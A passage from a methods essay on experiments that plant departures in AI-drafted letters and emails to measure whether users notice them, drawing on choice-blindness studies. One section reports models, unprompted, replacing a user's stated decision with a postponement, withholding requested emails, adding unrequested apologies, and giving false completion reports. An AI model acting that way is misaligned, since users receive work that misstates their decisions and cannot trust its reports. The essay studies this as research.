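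Plain compliance shows why it is risky to infer oversight from a mismatch between the letter and the later answer. In that group, 26 of 60 people named suspension at the end. Only seven people had sent nothing, so at least 19 of the 26 had sent a cancellation. The assistant had written exactly what they asked for, and there was no departure to miss. Such mismatches were actually at least as common here as in the substitution group:

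| | Plain compliance | Substituted letter |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 60 |
| Sent a letter | 53 | 52 |
| Named suspension at the end | 26 | 42 |
| Sent a letter at odds with their final answer | 19 to 26 | 11 to 18 |

The ranges in the last row are arithmetic from Yang's totals, which don't give the final answers of everyone who sent a cancellation.

Fewer than 11 people may therefore have missed the departure. Some of the 11 may have noticed the suspension, approved of it at the time and later decided again to cancel. Others may have seen it as a first step towards leaving, or recognised the mistake and sent the letter anyway to finish a paid session.

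At most 45 people sent the suspension letter without noticing the substitution. The total who failed to notice could be higher, because the eight who sent nothing may also have missed it. Only the seven who got a corrected letter clearly noticed, so as many as 53 of the 60 (88%) could have missed it.

The compliance group could provide a rough correction. If 43% of people end up naming suspension anyway, about 20 of the 45 would have done so, which leaves 25 or 26 unexplained approvals. The 43% figure looks fairly reliable because 41.7% of the 24 people in another condition who declined to hear the assistant's view also ended up naming suspension.

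But the subtraction works only if the people who drifted had noticed that the letter asked for a suspension and approved it for that reason. Most of those who drifted under compliance sent a cancellation, so they either changed their minds after sending it or sent it despite no longer agreeing with it. Neither possibility suggests that they were checking the letter against what they wanted.

The substitution raised the number of people who named suspension from 26 to 42, and Yang estimated that it roughly tripled the odds of naming it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 to 6.48. Asking a random half of the participants about their intent just before the letter appeared would have shown how much drift came earlier. Yang also proposes varying whether the assistant offers the alternative separately, embeds it in the letter or asks the user to reconfirm it.

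### How accepting the wrong outcome changes later answers

Choice-blindness experiments give good reason to think that some of the 34 adopted suspension after the fact. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) studied whether a false outcome affects people's later choices. According to the summary in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task* (Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson, 2015), participants gave higher ratings to faces they had first rejected and then been given as their own choice. They were also more likely to choose those faces in a second round, mainly when they had not detected the swap.

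Political opinions can shift in the same way. Strandberg and colleagues' participants rated the same issues again on paper a few minutes after going over the altered answers, and again about a week later. Pärnamets and colleagues tested memory instead. They had 37 students choose between pairs of faces, swapped some of the outcomes and, after a filler task of about fifteen minutes, asked the students whether they had chosen a given face.

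| Later answer | After accepting a false outcome | After correcting or detecting it | With no false outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion now on the opposite side, minutes later (Strandberg and colleagues) | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| Opinion now on the opposite side, a week later (Strandberg and colleagues) | 41% | 10% | 12% |
| Wrong about which face they had chosen (Pärnamets and colleagues) | 56.4% | 27.4% | 21.9% |

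The 73% overstates the effect of accepting a change, because people with weaker opinions were more likely to accept one. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, corrected or not, because the altered answers were chosen at random. In that comparison, alteration weakened the original opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes and by about 5 points after a week. The researchers replicated their findings with another 232 people.

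The students in the memory experiment still recognised the faces, about equally well whether or not they had detected a swap. But after an undetected swap, they did worse than chance at saying which face they had picked. A user might likewise remember the details of her request well but be wrong about which option she had asked for.

Even people who object may not return to their original answer. In the kidnapping experiment, Stille and colleagues found that 64% of participants' corrections still leaned towards the planted answer and only 17% matched the original mark exactly. When participants had accepted a false answer, 68% of their later recollections moved towards it, whereas only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. The experimenter therefore has to score an output against the saved instruction, not the user's later account.

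These results seem to conflict with those of Sagana and colleagues, whose participants almost never adopted the false rating. One likely reason is that those participants already knew about the alterations when they tried to recall their ratings. Stille and colleagues gave no such warning, and their participants may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told the experimenter. In the faces experiment, recalled ratings did drift slightly toward the alteration. People may rely on the record until they have reason to doubt it, and then be able to recall what they originally wanted.

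### The order of questions

Every question after sign-off gives something away, so the least revealing should come first. After the last output, the experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Ask whether anything in the output needs improving.
2. With the instruction and output out of sight, ask what the output recommended and what the participant had requested.
3. Ask what she wants to happen now.
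4. Show the faithful and departing versions side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which she would send, allowing "either" as an answer.
5. Describe the manipulation and ask whether she noticed it.

More participants reported a swap as Taya and colleagues moved from open to explicit questions. During the task, 37.5% objected at least once. An open question about problems brought the total to 75%. The researchers then described two groups, one of which had received swapped faces, and 81.3% placed themselves in that group. The researchers warned that some of these later reports could be guesses. Sagana and colleagues revealed the alterations before handing out their questionnaire on detection, and they recommend that future studies ask about detection before testing recall.

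Asking a participant first what she requested may push her to say that she still wants it, and asking first what she wants now may change how she remembers the request. The experimenter can reverse the order of the two questions for a random half of participants and check whether the answers differ. Participants who received a faithful output should answer the same questions in the same order.

Asking participants for reasons needs particular care. Strandberg and colleagues asked only some participants to explain their answers, and those who explained an altered answer shifted further towards it than those who only confirmed it. Explanations are useful evidence about what someone noticed, but if an experimenter asks the treasurer to defend the proposal and then asks what she wants, defending it may change her answer. Collecting explanations from a separate group is safer.

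### Debriefing

Experimenters should tell participants what was changed before they leave, but an explanation alone may not undo the effects. In an experiment reported in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people made what they believed were choices between equally attractive faces. They still rated the "chosen" faces higher after learning that the choices had been random.

Research on false information is more encouraging about debriefing. In *Debriefing works*, participants reported fewer false memories of fake news stories a week after a detailed debriefing. They also believed the stories less, and no longer believed most of the false memories that remained. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, debriefing removed the effect of doctored videos on what people believed they had done, but the results for memory were partly different. However, the evidence on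 whether debriefing works is scant, according to *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*.

To measure how long a changed preference lasts, an experimenter has to delay the debriefing. Strandberg and colleagues waited until after the final survey, so some participants spent a week with political opinions that the experiment had shifted. Taya and colleagues debriefed everyone on the first day and found no remaining preference change about two weeks later, but they can't tell whether it faded by itself or the debriefing removed it. For most studies of AI work, learning how long the change lasts doesn't justify leaving participants misled after they go home.

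The debriefing should show the participant her saved instruction beside both versions of the output, point out the sentence that differs, and let her decide again. If the task was her own, the debriefing has to happen before the output can cause harm. The treasurer's "send" button should deliver the proposal to the experimenter, not the board, and she should leave with the version that recommends the repair.

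## Constructing the planted deviations

An experimenter can show the treasurer exactly where an output departs from her instruction only because the experimenter wrote the departure. Knowing where the departures are also lets the experimenter count the ones she misses. A researcher who searched for departures in outputs that users approved in ordinary work would overlook some and couldn't tell how many. If the researcher instead plants 40 departures and users object to 12, the users have missed 28, and the detection rate is 30%.

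Planting deviations also gives a rough estimate of how many other departures users missed. Suppose users notice 30% of the planted deviations and also object to 6 departures that nobody planted. If they notice both kinds at the same rate, there were about 20 unplanted departures, and users missed about 14. The estimate works only if both kinds are equally easy to notice, so planted deviations should resemble the departures that AI systems produce on their own.

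### Departures and factual errors

Many studies plant factual errors instead. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built chatbots, and a hidden step rewrote some replies to be wrong but still fluent and in the right style. Someone who knew the subject could have found those errors without knowing what the student had asked for.

A second reviewer can catch a departure from the treasurer's instructions only by checking the output against her request. The contractor can point out a wrong price in the boiler proposal even if she missed it, but a recommendation to replace the boiler will look sensible to a contractor who hasn't seen what she asked for.

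*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) separates noticing a choice an AI system has made from judging whether the choice is right. A reader can fail at either when the output contains a factual error. She may overlook a wrong price, or read it carefully and not know it is wrong. When an output contradicts an explicit instruction, the person who gave the instruction should find it easy to judge the choice, so the main difficulty is noticing it.

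To check that a planted deviation is wrong only because it departs from the instruction, the experimenter can give the output to a competent reader who hasn't seen the instruction. If the reader finds nothing wrong, only someone who knows the instruction can detect the deviation. Some deviations will also be factual errors, such as a wrong contract length that anyone holding the contract could correct. The experimenter can keep these but should report them separately.

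### Five kinds of departure

Suppose the treasurer types a second request: "Write to Mr Patel at the heating firm and turn down their offer of a five-year maintenance contract. Thank him for visiting last week. Be friendly but don't apologise." An assistant could depart from these instructions in at least five ways.

| Kind of departure | Example | Importance to the treasurer | Visibility in the text |
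|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped requirement | No thanks for the visit | Low | Low: nothing on the page is wrong |
| Altered value | A three-year contract instead of a five-year one | Medium | Low: one word |
| Replaced decision | A promise to answer later instead of a refusal | High | Medium: half a sentence |
| Unrequested addition | An invitation to bid for the boiler repair | High | High: a whole sentence about something else |
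| Changed tone or emphasis | A refusal with several apologies | Medium | Medium: a few phrases in different places |

These grades are guesses, and a study should replace them with data. Participants already rank their requirements before they see any output, and the rank of a requirement gives the importance of any departure that breaks it. For an unrequested addition, the experimenter can ask people outside the study how much they would mind it. To grade visibility, the experimenter can ask other people to compare the output with the instruction, telling them that there may be a departure. The share who find it and the time they take show how visible it is to someone who is looking.

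A deviation's importance doesn't depend on how much of the text it changes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) scores damage to documents such as recipes. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 can lower a recipe's score heavily, while rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all. A count of altered characters would treat the change of units as the larger deviation.

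Omissions are hard to see because readers fill the gap themselves. Glassman describes searching for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. The search engine's AI-generated answer gave high rates for women over 35. It left out that the source page had a higher rate for younger women and that all of the page's figures came from assisted reproduction. Without those facts, a reader would assume younger women had a lower rate. The treasurer could likewise fail to notice that an email leaves out the thanks, because she knows she is grateful.

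Importance and visibility may also be linked. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) had 73 experienced users rate failures of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Across 23 kinds of failure, users expected the more serious ones to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). The study did not test whether users could spot the failures. Some of the serious kinds, such as bypassing a security control, happen where the user isn't looking.

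The experimenter should vary the importance and visibility of departures separately. If all the important departures were also glaring, the experiment would overestimate how often users notice important ones. In a longer letter, for example, the same postponement could appear in the opening line for some participants and in the middle of the third paragraph for others. Since the decision matters equally in both places, any difference in detection would come from its position.

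### Writing a matched pair

The experimenter writes the faithful email first:

> Dear Mr Patel,
>
> Thank you for visiting us last week and for answering all our questions. We have discussed the five-year maintenance contract and have decided not to accept your offer. It was a pleasure to meet you.
>
> Kind regards

The departing version changes five words in the second sentence and nothing else:

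> Dear Mr Patel,
>
> Thank you for visiting us last week and for answering all our questions. We have discussed the five-year maintenance contract and have decided to give our answer later. It was a pleasure to meet you.
>
> Kind regards

Both emails have the same length and tone, and each would look fine to somebody who hadn't seen the request. They also share a last sentence, which had to suit both. If the faithful email had ended by wishing the firm success, the same ending would have clashed with the postponement in the other email and given participants an extra clue.

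The assistant's message above the email needs the same care. "Here is your email to Mr Patel" works because it is true of both versions. "I've turned down the offer" would be false above the postponement and could discourage the treasurer from checking. Such false reports make up 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from users' online posts. An experimenter who wants to measure their effect should add the false message for a random half of participants.

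Asking an AI model to write the departing version saves time but gives the experimenter less control over what changes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built 419 pairs of outputs, each with one output that follows an instruction and one that doesn't. They produced many of the departing outputs by having a model answer a closely related instruction. The experimenter could likewise ask for an email that postpones the answer. The email would read naturally because it faithfully answers a different request, but most of its other sentences would probably differ from the original too.

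Zeng and colleagues often wanted the departing output to be the more polished one, because they were testing whether polish would mislead AI evaluators. For the largest group of pairs, they took the faithful output from a weaker model and the departing one from a stronger source. In a study of users this would be a mistake, since someone might approve the departing email because it is better written. Zeng and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly for answers that looked good but were wrong, but most of its answers were either correct or obviously bad.

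Asking a model to edit only one sentence is also risky, because it may change more than it was asked to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise student essays about self-driving cars, in some cases asking them to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The grammar edit changed this to say that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". The experimenter should therefore make the change by hand, or compare the two versions word by word and undo any unintended changes.

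It also matters when the experimenter prepares the outputs. The rewriting step in the children's chatbots was tested during development, but it produced each wrong answer on the spot, so nobody could check an answer before a student read it. The step also ran only when another model had graded the student's own chatbot settings as poor, so students who wrote weaker settings saw more errors. Comparing how many errors each student caught would therefore partly reflect how well they wrote settings.

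Ghosh and colleagues avoided both problems by preparing and inspecting every AI draft in advance and giving all participants the same one. However, they put different types of error in different tasks, which they list as a limitation. If people catch a missing step in one task more often than a wrong step in another, either the type of error or the task could explain the difference. Preparing several departures for each task and assigning them at random solves this but requires more writing.

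### What judges should check

Before any participant sees the emails, at least two judges who didn't write them should check them against the treasurer's requirements, using the same blind procedure as for the sample outputs. The judges then compare the two versions side by side and list every difference that could matter to her. A separate group that isn't shown the instruction rates how well written each version is.

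The side-by-side comparison catches flaws that are easy to overlook while writing. For example, an earlier draft of the departing email might have promised an answer "in the spring", a date the treasurer never mentioned. She could then have objected to the date without noticing that the email no longer refused the offer, and the experimenter would have wrongly counted her as having detected the postponement.

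Judges can agree closely when only one of two outputs follows the instruction. In the collection by Zeng and colleagues, experts who had not curated the pairs agreed 94% of the time on which one did. The paper gives agreement of 66% and 63% for two earlier datasets, in which the outputs often differed only in matters of taste, and guessing would give 50%. If two judges disagree about a planted deviation, the experimenter should rewrite or drop it, because a participant who approves it may just agree with the more lenient judge.

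Changes in tone will probably fail this test more often than changes to decisions. The treasurer's ban on apologies helps because judges can spot an apology more easily than they can decide whether a letter is too soft.

AI models can help with checking but shouldn't make the final decision. Laban and colleagues compared general measures of document similarity, including GPT-5.4's judgement, with their own scoring rules for each type of document. The general measures explained at most a quarter of the variation in those scores. This result takes the researchers' own rules as the standard, but it suggests that a model may miss a small change with large consequences, and planted deviations are often changes of this kind.

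### Departures that models make unprompted

The planted deviation, a postponement in place of a refusal, resembles what Yang found models doing without being told to in a test that preceded the investment letter experiment. In that test, a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee called Alex four months earlier discussed the decision with the model for ten rounds. In some runs the executive defended the decision or wavered about it, then asked for a letter offering Alex the job back. In others the executive came to regret the decision, then asked for an announcement that the company would look for someone else.

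Six models went through this 270 times in all and wrote the requested letter 197 times. Of those letters, 71 (36%) contained changes the executive hadn't asked for. Most of these letters kept the decision but softened the message. DeepSeek V4-Pro changed 29 of its 44 letters, 28 of them by adding apologies, self-blame or conciliatory wording.

The changes were more serious in a second scenario, in which a founder discussed taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model wrote an email that replaced this decision with a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later. It withheld the email in another 45 runs and wrote what the founder had asked for in only 9. So 80% of the emails the founder received misstated the decision.

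| Model | Letters about Alex with unrequested changes | Faithful board emails | Board emails with a replaced decision | Board emails withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9 of 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 13 of 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29 of 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board emails) | 9 of 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
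| Total | 71 of 197 | 9 | 36 | 45 |

Yang designed both conversations so that the final request conflicted with what had come before, and each percentage comes from repeated runs of a single story. The 36% and 80% figures are therefore not estimates of how often assistants depart from instructions in ordinary use. When five of the models received the requests about Alex without any earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 letters. That comparison measured only whether they wrote a letter, so it doesn't show whether they would have added the apologies anyway.

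Whether the softened letters count as deviations is also debatable. Someone offering a former employee their job back might welcome an apology, and the executive hadn't forbidden one. Two AI judges sorted the letters by whether the decision was intact, softened or replaced. They disagreed on 30 of the 197, and Yang settled those alone. The figure of 71 therefore depends partly on one person's view of what counts as a change.

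The main lesson for an experimenter is that a replaced decision is realistic in a conversation where the user has leaned one way and then changed course. In the treasurer's study, she could first ask the assistant about the advantages of the maintenance contract, so that an email keeping the offer open would resemble a real failure. But she may then welcome the postponement, a problem that Yang's suspension letter also had.

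Users' own complaints give a wider range. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task in a way that the user had not expected. They sorted these into their 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. Several are useful models for planted deviations:

| Kind of failure | Share of descriptions | Possible plant |
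|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | 13.0% | The assistant sends an email that the user asked to see first |
| Execution deviation | 11.5% | The assistant agrees on an outline with the user and then writes to a different one |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | 7.5% | The assistant invites Mr Patel to bid for the boiler repair |
| Planning failure | 1.8% | The assistant plans three emails where one would do |

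This taxonomy mostly concerns how an agent works, while the five kinds of departure above concern the finished text. "Instruction violation", for example, includes ignoring a request to ask before editing. A user who sees only the finished email may be unable to notice this, so an experimenter who plants such a failure must also show her a record of the assistant's steps.

The number of plants of each kind shouldn't depend on the shares, because people post about failures that annoy them, and mostly about ones they have noticed. How common a kind of failure was on Reddit barely correlated with how often the 73 users had experienced it (0.03). The group that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans also fell from 31% of the descriptions to 21% over the eighteen months, so a set of plants needs updating as models improve.

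Mittal and colleagues also turned complaints into study material. For each kind of failure, they gave a model 10 to 15 real reports and had it write three short scenarios, each showing that one failure without naming it. They then reviewed the scenarios and asked outsiders whether each was clear and believable. A study could create planted deviations from real ones in the same way, keeping the deviation and replacing the task around it.

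The best guide to planting altered values and dropped requirements is the work on document editing by Laban and colleagues. They gave models an edit and then its reverse, such as splitting an account book into categories and merging it again, so that a perfect editor would return the original. After 20 such steps, three of the strongest models of spring 2026 had lost or damaged an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage across the tested models came from a few large failures. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. A realistic set of planted deviations for a current assistant would therefore contain more altered content than missing content, with long stretches free of deviations.

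### Consent and containment

Planted outputs must not reach anyone outside the study. Yang's investors and startup were fictional, so no letter could do harm. If participants write to real people, the software should redirect the send button to the experimenter and prevent participants from copying or downloading the text before the debriefing. An agent that can change files or make payments should work on copies and test accounts. The experimenter should also label every stored planted output, so that nobody later finds the postponement in a shared folder and mistakes it for the association's decision.

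Researchers also need to keep participants' approvals out of training data. Some developers train models on what users accept. If the treasurer's sign-off on the postponement were included, training would reward the kind of departure the study was meant to expose.

If participants are warned about planted departures, they will search for them instead of reading as they ordinarily would. The consent form can instead explain that the study uses AI outputs prepared by researchers, that the researchers will withhold some details until the end, and that participants may stop at any time without losing their payment. An ethics board should decide whether this is enough. Yang obtained approval before recruiting anyone, and told participants at the end that the assistant's replies were scripted. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues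 (2026) put errors into AI-made diagrams, also with ethics approval, informed consent and a debriefing.

Participants should be able to withdraw their data after the debriefing, because they don't know what they took part in until then. This could distort the detection rate, because people who missed an obvious departure may be embarrassed and more likely to withdraw. The experimenter can't keep the withdrawn answers, but can report how many people withdrew after each version of the output.

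### Planting deviations in live work

An organisation might want to test its staff on their real work, where they have something at stake and don't know they are in an experiment. This would answer the main objection to the studies with paid volunteers, but it would make nearly every step harder.

In a prepared study, judges have checked both the faithful email and the altered one. With a live assistant, the experimenter can't be certain that the supposedly faithful draft follows the instruction, because the assistant makes departures of its own. The experimenter may therefore plant a deviation in a draft that already contains one. Someone has to compare each draft with the instruction before the user sees it, which takes time and means reading the user's correspondence. Even then, the user may have requirements that no outsider knows about.

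Employees' consent is weaker because they may find it hard to refuse. Their managers should see only results for the whole group, and nobody should lose pay or standing for missing a planted deviation. Mr Patel hasn't agreed to anything, which is another reason to keep the altered email away from him. Researchers should not plant any deviations in work such as medical instructions or payments, where even one that escaped containment could do serious harm.

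Planted errors can also damage trust in a useful tool. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Even if planted errors are rare, employees who catch them may rely less on the assistant because its record looks worse than it is. Telling them which errors were planted should help, but a quick debriefing also reminds them to watch for more.

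The hardest problem is what to do once the treasurer has approved the altered email, which postpones the answer instead of refusing the offer. The software should hold the email until the debriefing, when she can choose which version to send. Suppose it sent the faithful version without telling her. If she had noticed the change and liked it, the software would have sent a refusal she no longer wanted. If she hadn't noticed, she might later remember having postponed the answer, as people in the choice-blindness experiments came to remember choices they hadn't made, and tell the board that the offer is still open.

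## Deciding what counts as noticing

Suppose the treasurer approves the email that postpones her answer to Mr Patel. When asked about it afterwards, she says it seemed softer than she had wanted, but she assumed she had worded the request badly. One experimenter would count the deviation as missed because she approved the email, and another would count it as noticed. One experimenter's detection rate could be several times the other's.

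In the computerised face study by Taya and colleagues, 32 people objected to only 27 of 160 swaps (16.9%) at the time, yet 81.3% of them eventually said they had received swapped faces. The first figure is a share of swaps, and the second is a share of people. Each person faced five swaps and needed to catch only one to count, so the share of people would be higher even if nobody had asked any questions.

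Published detection rates can also combine different kinds of noticing. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* gives a rate of 34.4% for pairs of neutral faces, about twice the figure from Singapore. But that rate counts both what participants reported at the time and what they reported later, so the two studies may not differ much.

### Ways to measure noticing

In AI work, detection is concurrent if it happens before the user signs off on the output and retrospective if it happens after. In covert detection, the user notices the departure but doesn't report it at the time, so the experimenter has to infer it from the user's later answers or from signs such as hesitation.

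| Measure | Kind of detection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous objection | Concurrent | Misses people who notice and stay silent |
| Refusal to approve | Concurrent | People hold outputs back for other reasons too |
| Graded questions afterwards | Retrospective | The questions suggest an answer |
| Picking out the altered items | Retrospective | Depends on remembering each item |
| Lower confidence | Covert | May only show a dislike of the content |
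| Longer response time | Covert | People pause for many reasons |
| Wider pupils | Covert | Needs a laboratory and many trials |

A refusal to approve is good evidence that the user noticed a departure only when the user gives a reason, because some of Yang's participants sent nothing even when the letter was right.

Taya and colleagues asked participants a series of graded questions. On the last page, they described the swaps and claimed that only one of two groups had received them. Participants who said they were in that group also reported how many swaps they had noticed "for sure" and how often "something seemed odd".

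That last page probably added little. By then, 24 of the 32 participants had mentioned the swaps. If all 24 placed themselves in the swapped group, only two of the other eight did the same, fewer than the four or so expected from random guessing.

A stricter version requires people to name the altered items. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) used it in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*. Their 119 participants watched films of minor crimes, tried to identify the culprits from photographs, and later had to justify identifications they had not made. The researchers recorded detection at three points: when participants saw the false identification, when they were asked whether anything had seemed strange, and when they were told that some identifications might have been altered and had to specify which ones.

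Participants who had heard beforehand that errors can occur in identification procedures objected sooner than the others, but the warning didn't raise the total detected by the end. Recording only the total would have missed the warning's benefit, which matters for a user about to send an email, who needs to notice an error before sending it.

### Reported at the time, identified afterwards

The best evidence that people can notice a change without saying so comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In the first of two experiments in Tübingen, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher for beauty in a photography contest. They then saw a single photograph for five seconds, presented as their choice. For 16 of the pairs, they explained aloud why they had picked it, but in eight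 of those 16 the photograph shown was the one they had rejected.

The researchers used no sleight of hand and gave participants time to look, but did not tell them to watch for errors. An experimenter stayed in the room throughout. Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything special, explained the swaps, and gave them a questionnaire about what they had noticed and said. Participants also took an unannounced memory test, in which they looked at a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a different order and marked the ones they thought had been swapped.

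Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56.4%) at the time and marked 277 (84.5%) on the sheet. They marked 115 of the 138 swaps they had clearly not commented on. On average, each person marked fewer than one pair that the researchers had left unchanged, so guessing explains few of the correct marks.

The difference was greatest on the first swap, when people had least reason to expect one. Of the 41 participants, 10 (24%) reported it, but 31 (76%) marked it later. Reports became more common as the swaps went on, so an average over eight swaps overstates how often people reported them at first. Grassi and colleagues offered half of the participants a better chance of winning a €50 voucher for correct choices, but this had no detectable effect on reporting.

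Ten people never reported a swap, yet they marked an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. When asked why they had said nothing, nine said they had thought the false outcomes were part of the experiment. Eight also said they had given reasons for the photograph on the screen. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then defended the wrong photograph.

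Those who had reported some swaps mostly gave a different explanation for the ones they did not report. Thirteen answered the question, which allowed more than one reason. Eleven had thought they pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected an error in the experiment. Some grew surer with more swaps. At the sixth swap, one said they had sometimes thought they had chosen the other picture and wondered if they were mistaken, but this time they were very sure.

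Marking a pair on the sheet doesn't prove that a participant noticed the swap when it happened. They might remember choosing the lake and explaining the mountain, but connect the two only after learning that there had been swaps. Answers to the earlier, open question are better evidence because nobody had mentioned swaps yet, and 30 of the 41 participants brought up the changed selections in their answers. Only one participant who had been silent throughout is known to have not mentioned the changes at that point either, though seven participants have no recorded answer.

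### The same test with faces

The second experiment gave a less clear result. Grassi and colleagues repeated the test with 23 new participants and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in the 2005 face experiment.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 185 (56.4%) | 110 (59.8%) |
| Marked afterwards | 277 (84.5%) | 80 (43.5%) |
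| Reported, marked or both | 302 (92.1%) | 132 (71.7%) |
| Neither | 23 (7.0%) | 48 (26.1%) |

A few ambiguous cases fall outside the last two rows.

With faces, participants marked fewer swaps afterwards than they had reported at the time. They failed to mark almost half of the swaps they had complained about, so the sheet was a poor record of what they had noticed. They also marked only 20 of the 68 swaps they had clearly not commented on. They may have noticed and forgotten some of the other 48, and never noticed others.

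Answers given after the debriefing are even less reliable. Before it, 11 of the 20 participants with a recorded answer had mentioned the false outcomes, but after it, all 22 who answered claimed to have noticed them. Some may have thought the changes too ordinary to mention earlier, as Grassi and colleagues suggest, but participants could also easily claim to have noticed the changes once they had been told about them.

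Other studies find that the gap between the two criteria varies. Sauerland and colleagues found a large gap among adolescents, but when younger children chose between toys, 51% detected the swap at the time and 53% to 54% afterwards. People who notice immediately may also differ from those who notice only afterwards. In their paper on memory, Sagana and colleagues describe a field study in which people who noticed a false identification only at the end had been more accurate in the original line-up, while people who objected immediately had not. Retrospective detection therefore seems to depend partly on how well someone remembers what they chose.

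This is a reason to test memory for AI outputs separately. A user who reviewed twelve similar emails may forget which one had the wrong decision, even if she frowned when she read it.

### Pupils, confidence and hesitation

Pupils widen with surprise and arousal, so Grassi and colleagues used an eye-tracker to look for a reaction that didn't depend on what participants said. In both experiments, pupils were wider on average after a swap than after an unaltered choice, including when the participant didn't report the swap. The researchers could use pupil size alone to tell swapped from unswapped trials with 65.5% accuracy for the photographs and 60.8% for the faces. They could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones better than chance.

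The researchers take this as a sign that participants also noticed swaps they didn't report. For swaps that participants marked later, the two kinds of evidence agree. Swaps that participants neither reported nor marked are harder to interpret. With photographs, pupils were only slightly wider in these cases, and there were just 16 usable trials from 11 people. With faces, pupils were clearly wider than after an unaltered choice. Participants may have noticed those swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have reacted to a mismatch they never became aware of.

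According to Grassi and colleagues, an earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets, Johansson and others also found wider pupils on swaps that participants accepted. Pärnamets and colleagues attributed this to mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap. Unlike the Tübingen experiments, their study found a larger reaction to swaps that people detected. Pupil size can't distinguish between these interpretations because effort and surprise both widen the pupil.

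It is also a poor measure for emails. In Tübingen, participants looked at the centre of the screen while researchers showed them pictures matched for brightness. Someone reading an email moves her eyes constantly and may reach the altered sentence at any moment.

Asking about confidence takes less work. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich et al., 2017) describes an online survey in Argentina that showed people four of their answers again, two of which had been moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and then said whether they wanted to change it. Their confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for moved answers they chose not to change, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength.

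The researchers called this "unconscious detection". A simpler explanation is that people feel less sure of an opinion they don't hold, whether or not they notice a change. Similarly, the treasurer might give the postponing email a lower mark because it reads less well to her. Low confidence is a reason to ask her more questions, but the experimenter shouldn't count it as detection.

Response times are easy to record, but the evidence on them conflicts. Pärnamets and his colleagues found that participants took longer to respond to swaps they accepted than to unaltered choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, participants took about as long to explain unnoticed swaps as unaltered choices, and the explanations were similar in length. If an experimenter uses reading time, the fair comparison is with people who read the faithful version of the same email.

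### Asking people what they asked for

*Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) reports a more direct test, in which people said one word and heard themselves say another. The 78 participants wore sound-insulating headsets and named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. On four occasions, the researchers blocked the sound of a participant's voice and played a recording of the same person saying a different colour, such as "gray" when she had said "green".

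The screen then showed the question "What did you say?" The same question appeared after four trials without a substitution, and people answered correctly 99.4% of the time, so the question itself caused almost no mistakes. The researchers used interviews at the end to decide which substitutions each person had detected and how certain the person had been.

When the recording was well timed, participants detected 32% of the substitutions but were certain about no more than 4%. They were less sure of the rest, and sometimes doubted whether anything unusual had happened. Counting only certain detections would therefore give a rate at most one-eighth as high.

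On the substitutions they had not detected, participants answered in several ways:

| Response to an undetected substitution | Share |
|---|---|
| Answered with the word they had heard | 38.5% |
| Corrected themselves, as if they had misspoken | 16.5% |
| Answered with the word they had really said, but later told the interviewer they thought they had made a mistake | 29.7% |
| Answered with the word they had really said, with no clear sign of what they believed | about 15% |

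People in the first three groups, 85% in all, believed they had said the inserted word. Yet those in the third group gave the right answer. They still remembered which colour had been on the screen, so they knew what they should have said.

The equivalent question for AI work is "What did you ask for?", and a correct answer has the same weakness. The treasurer may say that she asked for a refusal because she still wants to refuse the offer, whatever she understood from the email. Lind and colleagues needed interviews to find this out, but an experimenter with an email can learn much more by also asking, "What does the email tell Mr Patel?"

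| She says she asked for | She says the email gives | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | A postponement | She knows about the departure, at least once asked |
| A refusal | A refusal | She missed it |
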